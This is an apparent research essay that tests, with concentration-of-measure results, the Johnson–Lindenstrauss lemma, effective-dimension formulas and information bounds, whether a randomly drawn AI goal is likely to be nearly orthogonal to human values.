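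If F is Lipschitz with a modest L, the lemma implies that F(g) is close to its median M for almost all g, but it gives no information about M. Two people can therefore accept the lemma and still disagree about M. One might expect almost any AI to leave people a comfortable share of the universe, while the other expects almost any AI to take the Earth apart for raw materials.

When Klartag uses the lemma in a proof, he first shows that a quantity is close to some unknown value for most directions, then calculates an average to find that value. An argument about AI goals also has to find the value, which can't be derived from the number of dimensions.

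The cosine has a median of zero because replacing g with −g reverses its sign. F also has a median of zero if F(−g) = −F(g). This holds when the options are symmetric about zero, so that for every option the AI could choose, there is another that humans value at the opposite amount. A ball of options with radius R, centred at zero, has this symmetry. The AI picks the point Rg from the ball, so F(g) is R times the cosine.

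If we move the centre of the ball to a point c, F(g) becomes h·c plus R times the cosine, and its median becomes h·c, the human value of the option at the centre. A random goal then tends to lead to a good outcome if that option is good and a bad one if it is bad, with almost no exceptions when |h·c| is large compared with R/√d.

In the most common stories of disaster, F doesn't change sign when g does. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible might both seize the world's resources to get their way. F(g) and F(−g) would then both be terrible, and if most pairs of opposite goals are like this, the median is terrible too. This may well be right, but the pessimism comes from the claim about seizing resources. The lemma adds only that exceptions are rare if F changes slowly enough.

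### When the best option jumps

Over the ball, F does change slowly. The AI's choice, Rg, moves smoothly as g turns, so F is Lipschitz with L = R.

But a smooth set of options doesn't guarantee a small L. Suppose the options form a thin ellipsoid, extending 1 unit either way along h and only 0.01 units in every perpendicular direction. When g is nearly perpendicular to h, turning g slightly towards h moves the best option a long way, and L is 100. In 10,000 dimensions d/L² is 1, so the lemma gives almost no information. Calculating F directly shows that it ranges from −1 to 1, and that about half of random goals give a value above 0.56 or below −0.56, even though almost all of them have a cosine with h within 0.03 of zero.

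If the set of options has corners, F can fail to be Lipschitz. In the earlier example, the options are five uses for a plot of land and all gambles between them, and each use chosen with certainty is a corner. The AI builds a park, which humans score at 5. If we gradually change g until the AI slightly prefers a hospital, the human score jumps from 5 to 10. An arbitrarily small change in g can cause this jump, so no value of L is large enough.

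More dimensions don't make F more predictable in this case. An isotropic draw is symmetric across outcomes, so each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, whether the list has five outcomes or a million. F has the same distribution as the human score of an outcome picked at random from the list. If humans score half the outcomes at 10 and half at 0, F is equally likely to be either. The lemma still implies that the cosine between g and h is almost certainly close to zero, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty in F.

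Whether F is nearly constant over a set with corners can depend on h. Suppose the AI can set each of d features anywhere from −1 to 1, so that the options form a cube. It sets each feature to 1 or −1, matching the sign of that feature's weight in g, so F jumps whenever a weight that matters to humans changes sign. If humans care equally about all the features, F behaves like the sum of d fair coin tosses, each counted as 1 or −1, and its typical size is 1/√d of its maximum. F is then nearly constant relative to its range, but not because of Lévy's lemma. If humans care about only one feature, a random goal is equally likely to give them everything they want or the exact opposite, however many dimensions there are.

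Yes-or-no properties also jump from one value to another. Suppose humanity would survive under exactly half of all possible goals. The isoperimetric inequality then implies that in 10,000 dimensions, about 99% of goals are within 0.03 radians (less than two degrees) of the boundary between survival and extinction. Klartag calls such a boundary a "non-linear equator". Almost every goal would be close to one with the opposite result, and we couldn't use the lemma to predict which result to expect.

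Jumps can sometimes be replaced with steep ramps, which are Lipschitz. Klartag does this in a proof about random projections, where the slope of the ramps grows no faster than d^(1/8). That is far below √d, so the lemma still gives a useful bound. In the cube where humans care about one feature, the AI's weight on that feature is typically about 1/√d in size, so a ramp narrow enough to imitate the jump for most goals must have a slope well above √d, which makes the bound useless.

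## The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and sets of nearly orthogonal vectors

While Lévy's lemma concerns one random goal at a time, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns a whole set of points. Any N points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped into a space of roughly (log N)/ε² dimensions so that every distance between them changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss needed this result for a theorem about extending Lipschitz functions, according to Matoušek's *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. It is now a basic tool in algorithm design because it lets a computer work with far fewer coordinates.

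The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma has no bearing on which goal an AI will have. Neither does a closely related result, which shows that a high-dimensional space can hold an enormous number of nearly orthogonal vectors. The lemma is easy to mistake for further evidence that an AI's goal will be unrelated to human values, because its proof uses random directions and the related result is about near-orthogonality.

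### The proof

To reduce points from D coordinates to k, we fill a k × D matrix M with independent standard normal numbers, multiply each point by M, and divide by √k. Gupta's course notes, *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma*, give a short proof that this map works.

First, the map is linear, so the difference between two mapped points is the map of their difference. To preserve the distance between x and y, we only need to preserve the length of x − y. Let v be x − y scaled to length 1. Each coordinate of Mv is a sum of independent normal numbers weighted by the entries of v, so it is also a standard normal number, whatever the direction of v. The squared length of v after the map is therefore the average of k squared standard normal numbers, which we call Z and which has mean 1.

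Next, Z is rarely far from 1. If X is a standard normal number and t is between 0 and 1/2, the average of exp(tX²) is 1/√(1 − 2t). Since Z combines k independent squares, Markov's inequality (a positive quantity exceeds a times its mean with probability at most 1/a) gives

P(Z ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ [exp(−t(1 + ε)) / √(1 − 2t)]^k.

The right side is smallest at t = ε/(2 + 2ε), where it equals exp(−(k/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). This is at most exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). A similar calculation shows that Z falls below 1 − ε with probability at most exp(−kε²/4), which is a smaller bound.

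The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. N points form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If

k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

each pair fails with probability at most 2/N², and the sum over all pairs is at most 1 − 1/N. So there is some chance that every pair succeeds, which means that a suitable map exists. This threshold comes from Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*. Instead of using a matrix of normal numbers, they project the points onto a random k-dimensional subspace and stretch the result, as Johnson and Lindenstrauss did originally.

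### A million points

For a million points and ε = 0.1, ln N is about 13.8 and ε²/2 − ε³/3 is about 0.00467, so the threshold is 11,842 dimensions. Here ε bounds the relative error in squared distances, so the distances change by at most about 5%. If a 10% error in the distances is acceptable, about 3,500 dimensions are enough.

Dasgupta and Gupta's argument guarantees only a one in a million chance that a given random map works, because it rounds the failure probabilities up. Adding the two tail bounds directly gives a chance of at least 60% at 12,000 dimensions and more than 99.9% at 15,000.

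The threshold doesn't depend on the original dimension D, so a million goals need the same number of dimensions whether each goal has 20,000 coordinates or a billion. The threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so doubling the number of goals adds about 600 dimensions. The value vectors of 8 billion people would need about 19,500 dimensions.

For some sets of points, no map can do much better. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, construct sets for which every map, linear or not, needs at least a constant multiple of (log N)/ε² dimensions, for nearly all relevant values of ε. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proves that the number of dimensions needed in the worst case is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of D, N − 1 and log(2 + ε²N)/ε². For a million points and ε = 0.1, this lowers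 the logarithm from 13.8 to 9.2, but the constant is unspecified, so the result doesn't improve on the figure of 11,842.

Goals that resemble one another may need fewer dimensions than the worst case requires. Matoušek mentions a theorem by Klartag and Shahar Mendelson that replaces log N with a quantity that depends on the set's structure and is sometimes smaller.

### Correlated goals stay correlated

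A map that preserves distances also roughly preserves angles. If we include the origin among the points, the map preserves the lengths of the vectors too, and the inner product of u and v depends only on three lengths:

u·v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²)/2.

Jain uses this identity to show that the map approximately preserves inner products. For two perpendicular unit vectors, Luisto (2025) shows in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* that the cosine of the angle between them after the map is at most 2ε/(1 − ε) in absolute value, or about 0.22 when ε = 0.1.

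Two goals with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two features have a cosine of 0.8. With ε = 0.1, their cosine after the map is between 0.75 and 0.84, and it usually changes much less than this range allows. Each row of the random matrix gives one number for each goal, and these pairs of numbers are a sample from a distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The cosine after the map is the sample correlation, which has a standard error of about 0.003 with 12,000 rows.

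Two goals that mostly agree still mostly agree after a random projection. In the theorem about random angles, h is fixed and g is random, whereas in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma both are fixed and only the map is random. The proof in *The Statistical Compass* (2026) likewise requires the projection to be isotropic but allows any list of points. Gupta's notes point out that we can even choose the map before we know the points. The lemma holds for both a million unrelated goals and a million slight variations on one goal, so it gives no reason to expect either.

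The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma weakens one argument from a large nominal dimension, which is that a random goal will have a cosine of around 0.00003 with human values because a full description of a goal needs a billion coordinates. A million goals keep roughly the same angles when we rewrite them with 12,000 coordinates, and isotropic goals drawn in that smaller space would have typical cosines of around 0.009. The rewriting doesn't preserve differences this small, so a cosine of 0.005 could easily come out negative. But if we only need angles to within a few degrees, a billion coordinates may be far more than necessary.

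### How many nearly orthogonal goals fit

At most d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If we apply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to N perpendicular unit vectors and the origin, we can map them into about (log N)/ε² dimensions while keeping the vectors nearly perpendicular. Gupta's notes invert this relation to show that d dimensions have room for at least exp(cε²d) unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are all between −ε and ε, where c is a constant.

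We can also prove this directly by choosing goals one at a time. Each goal excludes every goal whose cosine with it exceeds ε in absolute value. The excluded goals fill a share p of the sphere, where p is the tail probability for one pair and is at most exp(−dε²/2). After M choices, we have excluded at most a share Mp. As long as Mp is less than 1, we can add another goal, so we can choose at least 1/p goals, which is at least exp(dε²/2). Kainen and Kůrková, in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, reach the same bound by counting the caps needed to cover the sphere.

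In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, p is 1.2 × 10⁻²³, so at least 8 × 10²² nearly orthogonal goals fit. In 1,000 dimensions the same argument guarantees only about 650, fewer than the 1,000 exactly perpendicular axes. Kainen and Kůrková report that for ε below about 1/d, the maximum is still d, the same as for exactly perpendicular goals.

Kainen and Kůrková consider vectors with 1,000 coordinates, of which ten are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero. Each vector could represent the goals of an agent that cares equally about ten features out of a thousand and wants more of some and less of the others. They estimate that a set could contain more than 16 million of these vectors with no pairwise cosine beyond 0.2, though the formula they use becomes exact only as the number of coordinates grows.

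In a survey, Luisto searches by computer for sets of nearly orthogonal vectors in dimensions typical of language models. The methods include drawing random vectors, projecting perpendicular vectors down from a higher dimension, and gradually pushing vectors apart. The table gives the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors in the best sets found.

| Number of vectors | 128 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
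|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.148 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.197 | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.032 |
| 8,000 | 0.246 | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.053 |

A space of 768 dimensions holds at least 8,000 vectors whose pairwise cosines are all within 0.1 of zero. The theoretical bounds are of little use at this size. By Luisto's calculation, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees only 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, even when cosines can be as large as a third, and at a threshold of 0.1 it doesn't guarantee more vectors than there are perpendicular axes until about 30,000 dimensions. An argument based on area gives an upper limit of about 10¹³⁴, but the same argument gives a limit of about 10¹¹⁶ for exactly perpendicular vectors, when the true maximum is 768.

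These sets are also more orderly than randomly drawn ones. Among 8,000 isotropic random vectors in 768 dimensions, we would expect the pair furthest from orthogonal to have a cosine of about 0.2 in absolute value.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The packing result shows that a great many mutually unrelated goals can exist. Like the orthogonality thesis, it is a claim about possibility, so the goals that agents actually have could still be mostly copies of a few.

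There is also room for very many goals close to human values. If we take a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors vᵢ, all perpendicular to h, then each goal 0.9h + 0.44vᵢ has a cosine of about 0.9 with h. In 10,000 dimensions we can again have more than 10²² of these goals, and any two have a cosine of about 0.81. They are crowded together, and if we count goals at equal spacing over the whole sphere, hardly any are this close to h. But treating each equally spaced goal as equally likely assumes the isotropic draw again, and the packing result doesn't justify that assumption.

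People's values probably don't come from such a draw, as the earlier example of two strangers from the same town suggests. If the values of all 8 billion people were isotropic draws in 10,000 dimensions, the chance that any two people had a cosine beyond ±0.1 would be less than one in 2,000.

Training, too, can produce vectors that are far from orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. Luisto also measured the input embeddings of 13 language models, which are the vectors a model stores for each word or part of a word. The average cosine between two of them was positive in every model, from 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In the smallest version of GPT-2 it was 0.27, in a space of 768 dimensions where the cosines between isotropic vectors would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.036. Word vectors aren't goals, so this is weak evidence about AI goals.

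### Human values as many separate concerns

The argument from near-orthogonality treats human values as a single vector. But people may have many separate concerns, such as health, friendship and fairness, each with its own vector h₁, …, h_k. A random goal is nearly orthogonal to each of them, but this doesn't make it nearly orthogonal to all of them together.

Suppose the k concerns are perpendicular to one another. Their weighted sums form a k-dimensional subspace, called their span. The projection of g onto the span is the weighted sum closest to g. If we rotate the space so that the concerns lie along the first k axes, the projection keeps the first k coordinates of g and replaces the others with zeros. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so the squared length of the projection averages k/d. Dasgupta and Gupta's proof relies on the same average, and Matoušek notes that the length is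 sharply concentrated around √(k/d).

With 10,000 concerns in 20,000 dimensions, the cosine between g and any one concern is typically about 0.007, and the largest of the 10,000 cosines is only about 0.03. But the projection of g onto the span of the concerns has a length of about 0.71, because 10,000 squared cosines averaging 1/20,000 each add up to a half. The angle between g and the span is almost always between 44 and 46 degrees.

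If the concerns aren't perpendicular, k is the dimension of their span, which may be much smaller than the number of concerns. Ten thousand concerns that are all mixtures of 50 basic ones span at most 50 dimensions, and the projection is then about 0.05 long. The concerns could also span the whole space, in which case every goal is a weighted sum of human concerns. The length of the projection therefore depends on how many dimensions human values span, which is an empirical question.

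A long projection doesn't mean that the AI wants what people want, because g is as likely to oppose each concern as to support it. With 10,000 perpendicular concerns, a random goal supports about 5,000 and opposes about 5,000, give or take 50. An AI with such a goal would have preferences about the things people care about, but on about half of them it would want the opposite of what people want. If we add the concerns with equal weights into a single vector h, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the cosine of g with h is again about 0.007.

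The cancellation requires the signs to be almost perfectly balanced, so a bias too weak to notice in any one concern can produce a substantial correlation when it acts on thousands of them. If training makes the AI support each concern with probability 60% instead of 50%, without changing the sizes of the weights, the cosine with h rises to about 0.11, sixteen times its typical size under an isotropic draw.

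## Random goals that are not drawn evenly in all directions

The 60% bias in the last example departs only slightly from an isotropic draw, yet it had a large effect on the cosine. Other departures look much larger but leave the cosine near zero. We can distinguish the two kinds using the mean and covariance of the distribution that goals are drawn from.

The mean, μ, is the average of all the goal vectors the process could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes how goals vary around that average. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of a goal's component along v. The trace, tr Σ, is the total variance, summed over all d axes.

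### Formulas for the cosine

Take two independent draws, g and g′. Independence makes the average of each product gᵢg′ᵢ equal to μᵢ², so the average inner product is |μ|². The average squared length of a draw is |μ|² + tr Σ. If lengths don't vary much, dividing the one by the other gives

mean cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ).

When μ = 0 the mean cosine is about zero, but individual cosines could still be large in either direction. To find their typical size, hold g fixed. The average of (g·g′)² over g′ is then gᵀΣg, and averaging that over g gives tr(Σ²), which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of Σ. Dividing by (tr Σ)² gives

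mean squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1 / effective dimension.

The effective dimension, (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), often called the participation ratio, is the number of directions over which goals really vary. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it is exactly n. If one of those n variances is then reduced, but not to zero, the effective dimension falls between n − 1 and n, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out. Its maximum is d, which it reaches for an isotropic draw.

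Human values aren't a second draw from the process, so we also need a formula for a fixed unit vector h. With μ = 0, the component of g along h has variance hᵀΣh, and

mean squared cosine with h ≈ hᵀΣh / tr Σ,

which is the share of the total variation that lies along h. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, derives the effective-dimension formula and also gives a version for two vectors with different covariances, tr(ΣᵤΣᵥ) / (tr Σᵤ · tr Σᵥ). The formula for h is the special case in which all of the second vector's variation lies along a single line.

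These formulas are all approximations because they divide by the average squared length instead of the actual lengths. For normally distributed goals with μ = 0, the squared length has a relative standard deviation of √(2/effective dimension), so the approximations are good when the effective dimension is large. They can fail badly when length depends on direction. Suppose 1% of goals are 100h or −100h and the rest are isotropic with length 1. The formula gives a mean squared cosine with h of 0.99, because the few long vectors dominate Σ, but the true value is about 0.01.

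Length that varies independently of direction does not affect the cosine. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, give an example in which a coin toss decides whether to stretch an isotropic normal vector. The vector's length does not concentrate near one value, but its direction is still isotropic. We can avoid the problem by scaling every goal to length 1 before computing μ and Σ, which makes all the formulas exact.

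### Ten thousand dimensions with uneven variances

The table gives the formulas' results for μ = 0, d = 10,000, and variance along axis i proportional to 1, 1/i or 1/i². "Typical" means the root-mean-square cosine.

| Variance along axis i | Effective dimension | Typical cosine of two draws | Typical cosine with h on axis 1 | Typical cosine with h on axis 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
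| 1/i | 58 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 1/i² | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.00008 |

With variances falling as 1/i, two random goals agree or disagree about as strongly as two isotropic goals in 58 dimensions would, even though all 10,000 coordinates vary. The typical cosine is 0.13 by this approximation and 0.12 by exact integration for normally distributed goals. With variances falling as 1/i², the effective dimension is 2.5, which is too small for the approximation to be accurate. It gives a typical cosine of 0.63, compared with 0.49 by exact integration, but the goals are far from orthogonal by either figure.

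The last two columns show that the effect of uneven sampling depends on the direction of h. A random goal will often have a large cosine with h, positive or negative, if h lies along the axis where goals vary most. If goals hardly vary along h, a random goal is even closer to orthogonal to it than under an isotropic draw.

A goal's squared cosines with the d axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d however lopsided the draw, and gains on some axes exactly balance losses on others. In the 1/i case, the first 1,021 axes each have a larger share of the variation than an isotropic draw would give them, and the other 8,979 each have a smaller one. If h were an isotropic draw, its typical cosine with g would be 1/√d whatever Σ was. The effective dimension gives the typical cosine only when h comes from the same distribution as g, because h then also tends to lie along the high-variance directions.

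Uneven variances also make large cosines much more common. If h lies along axis 1 and axis i has variance 1/i, a normally distributed goal in 10,000 dimensions has a cosine with h beyond ±0.5 about 9% of the time. Under an isotropic draw, the probability is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

Adding more coordinates may not bring random goals closer to orthogonal. For a fixed number of draws, Jung and Marron's main condition for the draws to become orthogonal as d grows is that tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² goes to zero, which means the effective dimension must grow without limit. Variances of 1/i meet this condition, but the effective dimension grows so slowly that it would reach 10,000 only at about 10⁵⁵ coordinates. Variances of 1/i² fail it, because their effective dimension never rises above 2.5. Jung and Marron also show that the condition fails when variances shrink exponentially, or when a few of them grow at least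 as fast as d while the others stay constant.

A single dominant direction can greatly reduce the effective dimension. If 10,000 directions start with equal variances, raising one variance to 101 times the others halves the effective dimension, and raising it to 1,001 times the others cuts the effective dimension to about 120. More moderate unevenness reduces it less. If no variance is more than ten times any other, a bound in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* implies an effective dimension of at least 1,000.

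Some researchers measure effective dimension by dividing each variance by the total, treating the results as probabilities, and taking the exponential of their entropy. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this measure is never less than the participation ratio and describes the two as broadly similar. With 10,000 variances falling as 1/i, however, the entropy measure is about 740 and the participation ratio is about 58. The entropy measure gives more weight to the many small variances, which contribute almost nothing to cosines, so it would badly overstate how orthogonal random goals are.

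### A shared mean

So far the average goal has been zero. Now suppose the average goal μ points along h, and |μ|² is a tenth of the average squared length of a goal. The average component of g along h is then |μ|, and dividing by the typical length of g gives a cosine of √0.1, or about 0.32. Two goals drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other.

Neither number depends on d, but the cosine becomes more predictable as d grows. If the remaining nine tenths of the squared length are isotropic, the cosine with h has a standard deviation of about 0.0095 in 10,000 dimensions, so almost every goal has a cosine between 0.29 and 0.35.

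Like the 60% bias, this tilt can be hard to see in any single coordinate. If h weights all coordinates equally, the tilt shifts each coordinate's mean by only a third of its standard deviation.

A shared mean μ helps humans only if it points towards h. If the angle between μ and h has cosine c, the average cosine of a goal with h is about 0.32c. When μ is perpendicular to h, AI goals resemble one another but not human values, and when c is negative, they tend to oppose human values. A positive average cosine among AI goals is therefore no evidence that they agree with human values.

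Subtracting the mean before computing the effective dimension can also change the result. In the example, the variation around the mean has an effective dimension of 10,000, but including the mean reduces this to 99. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) subtracts the mean when measuring the variety of language models' outputs, because the shared direction would otherwise dominate. This is sensible for measuring variety, but the resulting effective dimension can't rule out a tilt.

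### Goals clustered around h and −h

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI gets the goal 0.9h + 0.44v or its opposite, where v is a random unit vector perpendicular to h. Something like this could happen if training nearly always found human values but a sign error reversed the result half the time. Every goal then has a cosine with h of about 0.9 or −0.9, so none is close to orthogonal to h. The average cosine with h is still zero, as is the average cosine between two draws, because the mean goal is zero.

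Some language model researchers have made the mistake of inferring isotropy from an average cosine of zero. *IsoScore* (2021) and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) both criticize using the average cosine between random pairs of word vectors to measure how evenly those vectors fill their space. Subtracting the mean from a set of vectors brings this average to about zero, whatever the set's shape. The average *squared* cosine does show the clusters. It is 0.81 between a goal and h and about 0.66 between two goals, which corresponds to an effective dimension of 1.5.

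A large cosine can mislead people in a similar way. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the isotropic distribution in 768 dimensions as a baseline and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations, or 0.108, as significant. A cosine that large is good evidence against an isotropic draw, but weaker evidence that the two vectors have anything special in common. For example, if the variance along the i-th axis were proportional to 1/i, the effective dimension would be about 32, and unrelated draws would typically have a cosine of around 0.18 in magnitude.

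### The weakest conditions for near-orthogonality

Isotropy is sufficient for near-orthogonality but not necessary. Suppose each of the d entries of g is 1 or −1, chosen by independent fair coin tosses. Then g can point only to the 2ᵈ corners of a cube, so its distribution is far from isotropic in the full sense. But its cosine with h is (±h₁ ± h₂ … ± h_d)/√d, which still has mean zero and variance exactly 1/d.

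The cosine also satisfies the "common bound" for isotropic draws. The average of exp(±shᵢ) over a coin toss is cosh(shᵢ), which is at most exp(s²hᵢ²/2). Multiplying over all d coordinates gives at most exp(s²/2), because the squares of h's entries sum to 1. Setting s = ε√d and applying Markov's inequality shows that the cosine exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). This holds for every h, including one with all its weight on a single feature.

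The coordinates don't have to be coin tosses either. *Axis Tour* (2024) shows that the cosine between two random vectors approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/d if their coordinates are independent with mean zero, each vector's coordinates have equal variance, and no single coordinate dominates the inner product. Jung and Marron allow unequal variances and some dependence between coordinates, as long as the dependence weakens as coordinates get farther apart in some ordering.

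We can find the weakest possible condition for a given h by scaling all goals to length 1. The mean squared cosine with h is then exactly

(h·μ)² + hᵀΣh.

A cosine can't exceed 1 in size, so this number is small if and only if almost all goals are nearly orthogonal to h. For that to happen, both terms must be small, so goals must have little average tilt towards h and little of their variation can lie along it.

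To guarantee that random goals are nearly orthogonal to every possible h, we need a short μ and variation spread over many directions. With μ = 0, the largest share of the variation along any one direction is between 1/D and 1/√D, where D is the effective dimension. For variances of 1/i, these bounds are 0.017 and 0.131, and the largest share is 0.102, along axis 1. An effective dimension of 10,000 guarantees only that the typical cosine with any h is at most 0.1, while isotropic goals in 10,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.01.

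High nominal dimension guarantees neither condition, only that a process can't favour many perpendicular directions at once. In 10,000 dimensions, at most 100 perpendicular directions can have a mean squared cosine above 0.01 with the goals the process produces. A random goal is therefore nearly orthogonal to most directions, but this supports the argument from near-orthogonality only if h isn't one of the exceptions. If h were picked at random, it very likely wouldn't be one. But nobody picked human values at random, and the people who build and train AI systems have them, so the process may favour h.

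*Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* claims that geometry guarantees independence, then says that meaningful text and images occupy a thin, structured surface rather than filling the space uniformly. If so, the data don't come from the uniform draw that the claim relies on.

### Training as selection from an isotropic start

One could defend the isotropic draw as a description of the starting point, before training has used any information about what people want. We can then ask how much of that information is needed for training to produce a goal close to h.

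In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that an isotropic goal has a cosine above 0.5 with h is about 10⁻⁶⁴, or 2⁻²¹³, based on the exact distribution of the cosine. Suppose training uses k yes-or-no answers about h to choose among isotropic candidates. The answers have 2ᵏ possible patterns, so training can choose among at most 2ᵏ candidates. The chance that any of them has a cosine above 0.5 is at most 2ᵏ times 2⁻²¹³. With 200 answers, that is less than one in 5,000. Training therefore needs at least about 210 bits of information about h to have a good chance of finding a goal with a cosine above 0.5.

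Statisticians use the same reasoning to limit how badly analysts can overfit when they reuse a dataset. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) covers the version that counts possible outputs, and *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a more general one. If two quantities share k bits of "max-information", a worst-case measure, their dependence can multiply the probability of any event by at most 2ᵏ, apart from a small allowance for error. The bound is looser for mutual information, which is an average. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) shows only that very unlikely events stay somewhat unlikely when mutual information is low. In our example, a process could succeed half the time by learning 213 bits half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of about 105 bits.

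The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* also uses bits to measure how strongly any process selects its outcomes. The number of bits is the negative base-two logarithm of the probability that random selection would produce an equally good outcome. By this measure, producing a cosine above 0.5 takes 213 bits of optimization.

This requirement can be met. Blind trial and error would take around 10⁶⁴ attempts, but each informative answer can rule out half the remaining candidates, and 213 bits is only about 27 characters of plain text. The probability of reaching a given cosine by random draws shrinks exponentially with d, while the information needed grows linearly, at about 0.21 bits per dimension for a cosine of 0.5 and 1.2 bits for a cosine of 0.9. A goal with a million coordinates would need around 26 kilobytes of information about h to reach a cosine of 0.5.

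The number of bits needed also depends heavily on where training starts. In 10,000 dimensions, reaching a cosine above 0.5 takes about 2,080 bits from an isotropic start, but between four and five bits if the variance along axis i falls as 1/i and h lies on axis 1.

### What a bit of information buys

The lower bound assumes that training uses every bit perfectly. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026) analyse a more realistic case in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*. A "teacher" vector, which we can think of as h, labels random inputs, and a "student" vector is drawn at random from all the vectors that would have given the same labels. In the simplest version, the label is the sign of the inner product of h with the input, like a person's answer to which of two options is better.

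Each label rules out the vectors on the wrong side of a flat boundary and carries at most one bit. With α labels per dimension, the cosine between student and teacher is about 2α/π when α is small, so 100 labels in 1,000 dimensions give a cosine of about 0.06. Solving the equations for a cosine of 0.5 gives about 1,040 labels, about five times the minimum of 213. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous in this setting.

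Labels can be informative without making the student agree with the teacher. Benatti and colleagues also study labels that alternate as the inner product increases, so each label shows only whether the inner product falls in an odd or an even stripe. With fairly narrow stripes, each label carries almost a full bit. Yet at just under 3.2 labels per dimension, or about 3,200 labels in 1,000 dimensions, the student fits every label and has a cosine of only 0.006 with the teacher. With slightly more data, a typical student's cosine jumps to 0.97. But an efficient algorithm they examine stays at the low value until it has roughly 40 labels per dimension, according to their approximate formula.

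Learning a few bits can sometimes give an agent control over many more. The forum post *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation* describes a million-bit communication channel that an agent can unlock with a 50-bit password. The follow-up *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization but* adds that this works only if the world is already set up for it. Similarly, a few bits could be enough to specify human values to an AI. If the AI has already formed a thousand concepts and one of them is close to h, choosing that concept takes only about ten bits. The lower bound still holds, because the AI must have acquired the rest of the information about h when it formed the concept.

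### Directions the data don't reach

Information about h may cover some directions and miss others. Suppose every pair of options that people compare during training has the same level of biodiversity. Then no answer depends on how much the AI values biodiversity, and the comparisons provide no basis for changing that weight from its random starting value.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, work this out for a linear network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. They split the weights into directions according to how much the examples vary along each. The gap between a weight and its best-fitting value shrinks as exp(−λt/τ), where λ is the variation in the data along that direction, t is training time and τ sets the overall speed. A direction with a hundredth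 of the variation takes a hundred times as long to learn. Weights never change along directions with λ = 0, which Advani and Saxe call the "frozen subspace".

We can calculate the effect on the cosine by treating the network's weights as a goal, which is a large simplification for a modern AI system. Suppose training uses 250 error-free examples in 1,000 dimensions, with inputs pointing in random directions. The examples span 250 dimensions, which contain about a quarter of the squared length of h. Training matches that part of h exactly and leaves the weights in the other 750 dimensions at their random starting values. If the starting weights were as long as h, the trained goal has |μ|² = 0.25 and tr Σ = 0.75, and its average cosine with h is about 0.25. Two AIs trained on the same examples from different starting points also have an average cosine of about 0.25 with each other, and they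 differ only in the 750 dimensions that training left unchanged.

The leftover randomness depends on the training method. If the starting weights are close to zero, the trained goal consists almost entirely of the learned part of h, and the cosine doubles to 0.5. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that shrinks weights in the frozen directions during training, so the size of the starting weights no longer matters. An AI trained this way would be indifferent to biodiversity instead of having a random attitude to it. Neither method can recover the three quarters of h missing from the examples.

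## The choice of coordinates and of a probability measure on goals

Every cosine, mean and covariance so far depends on a list of outcomes or features, which we usually weighted equally. An agent's preferences don't determine what goes on the list or how much weight each entry gets. Both choices can change the angle between two goals, and they determine what counts as an isotropic draw.

### Weights on outcomes

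Suppose people can be healthy and rich, healthy and poor, sick and rich, or sick and poor. An agent that cares only about health has utilities u = (1, 1, −1, −1) over these four outcomes, and an agent that cares only about wealth has v = (1, −1, 1, −1). If the outcomes have weights w₁ to w₄ that add up to 1, with w₁ = w₄ and w₂ = w₃, then both goals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄.

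| Weights | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 90° |
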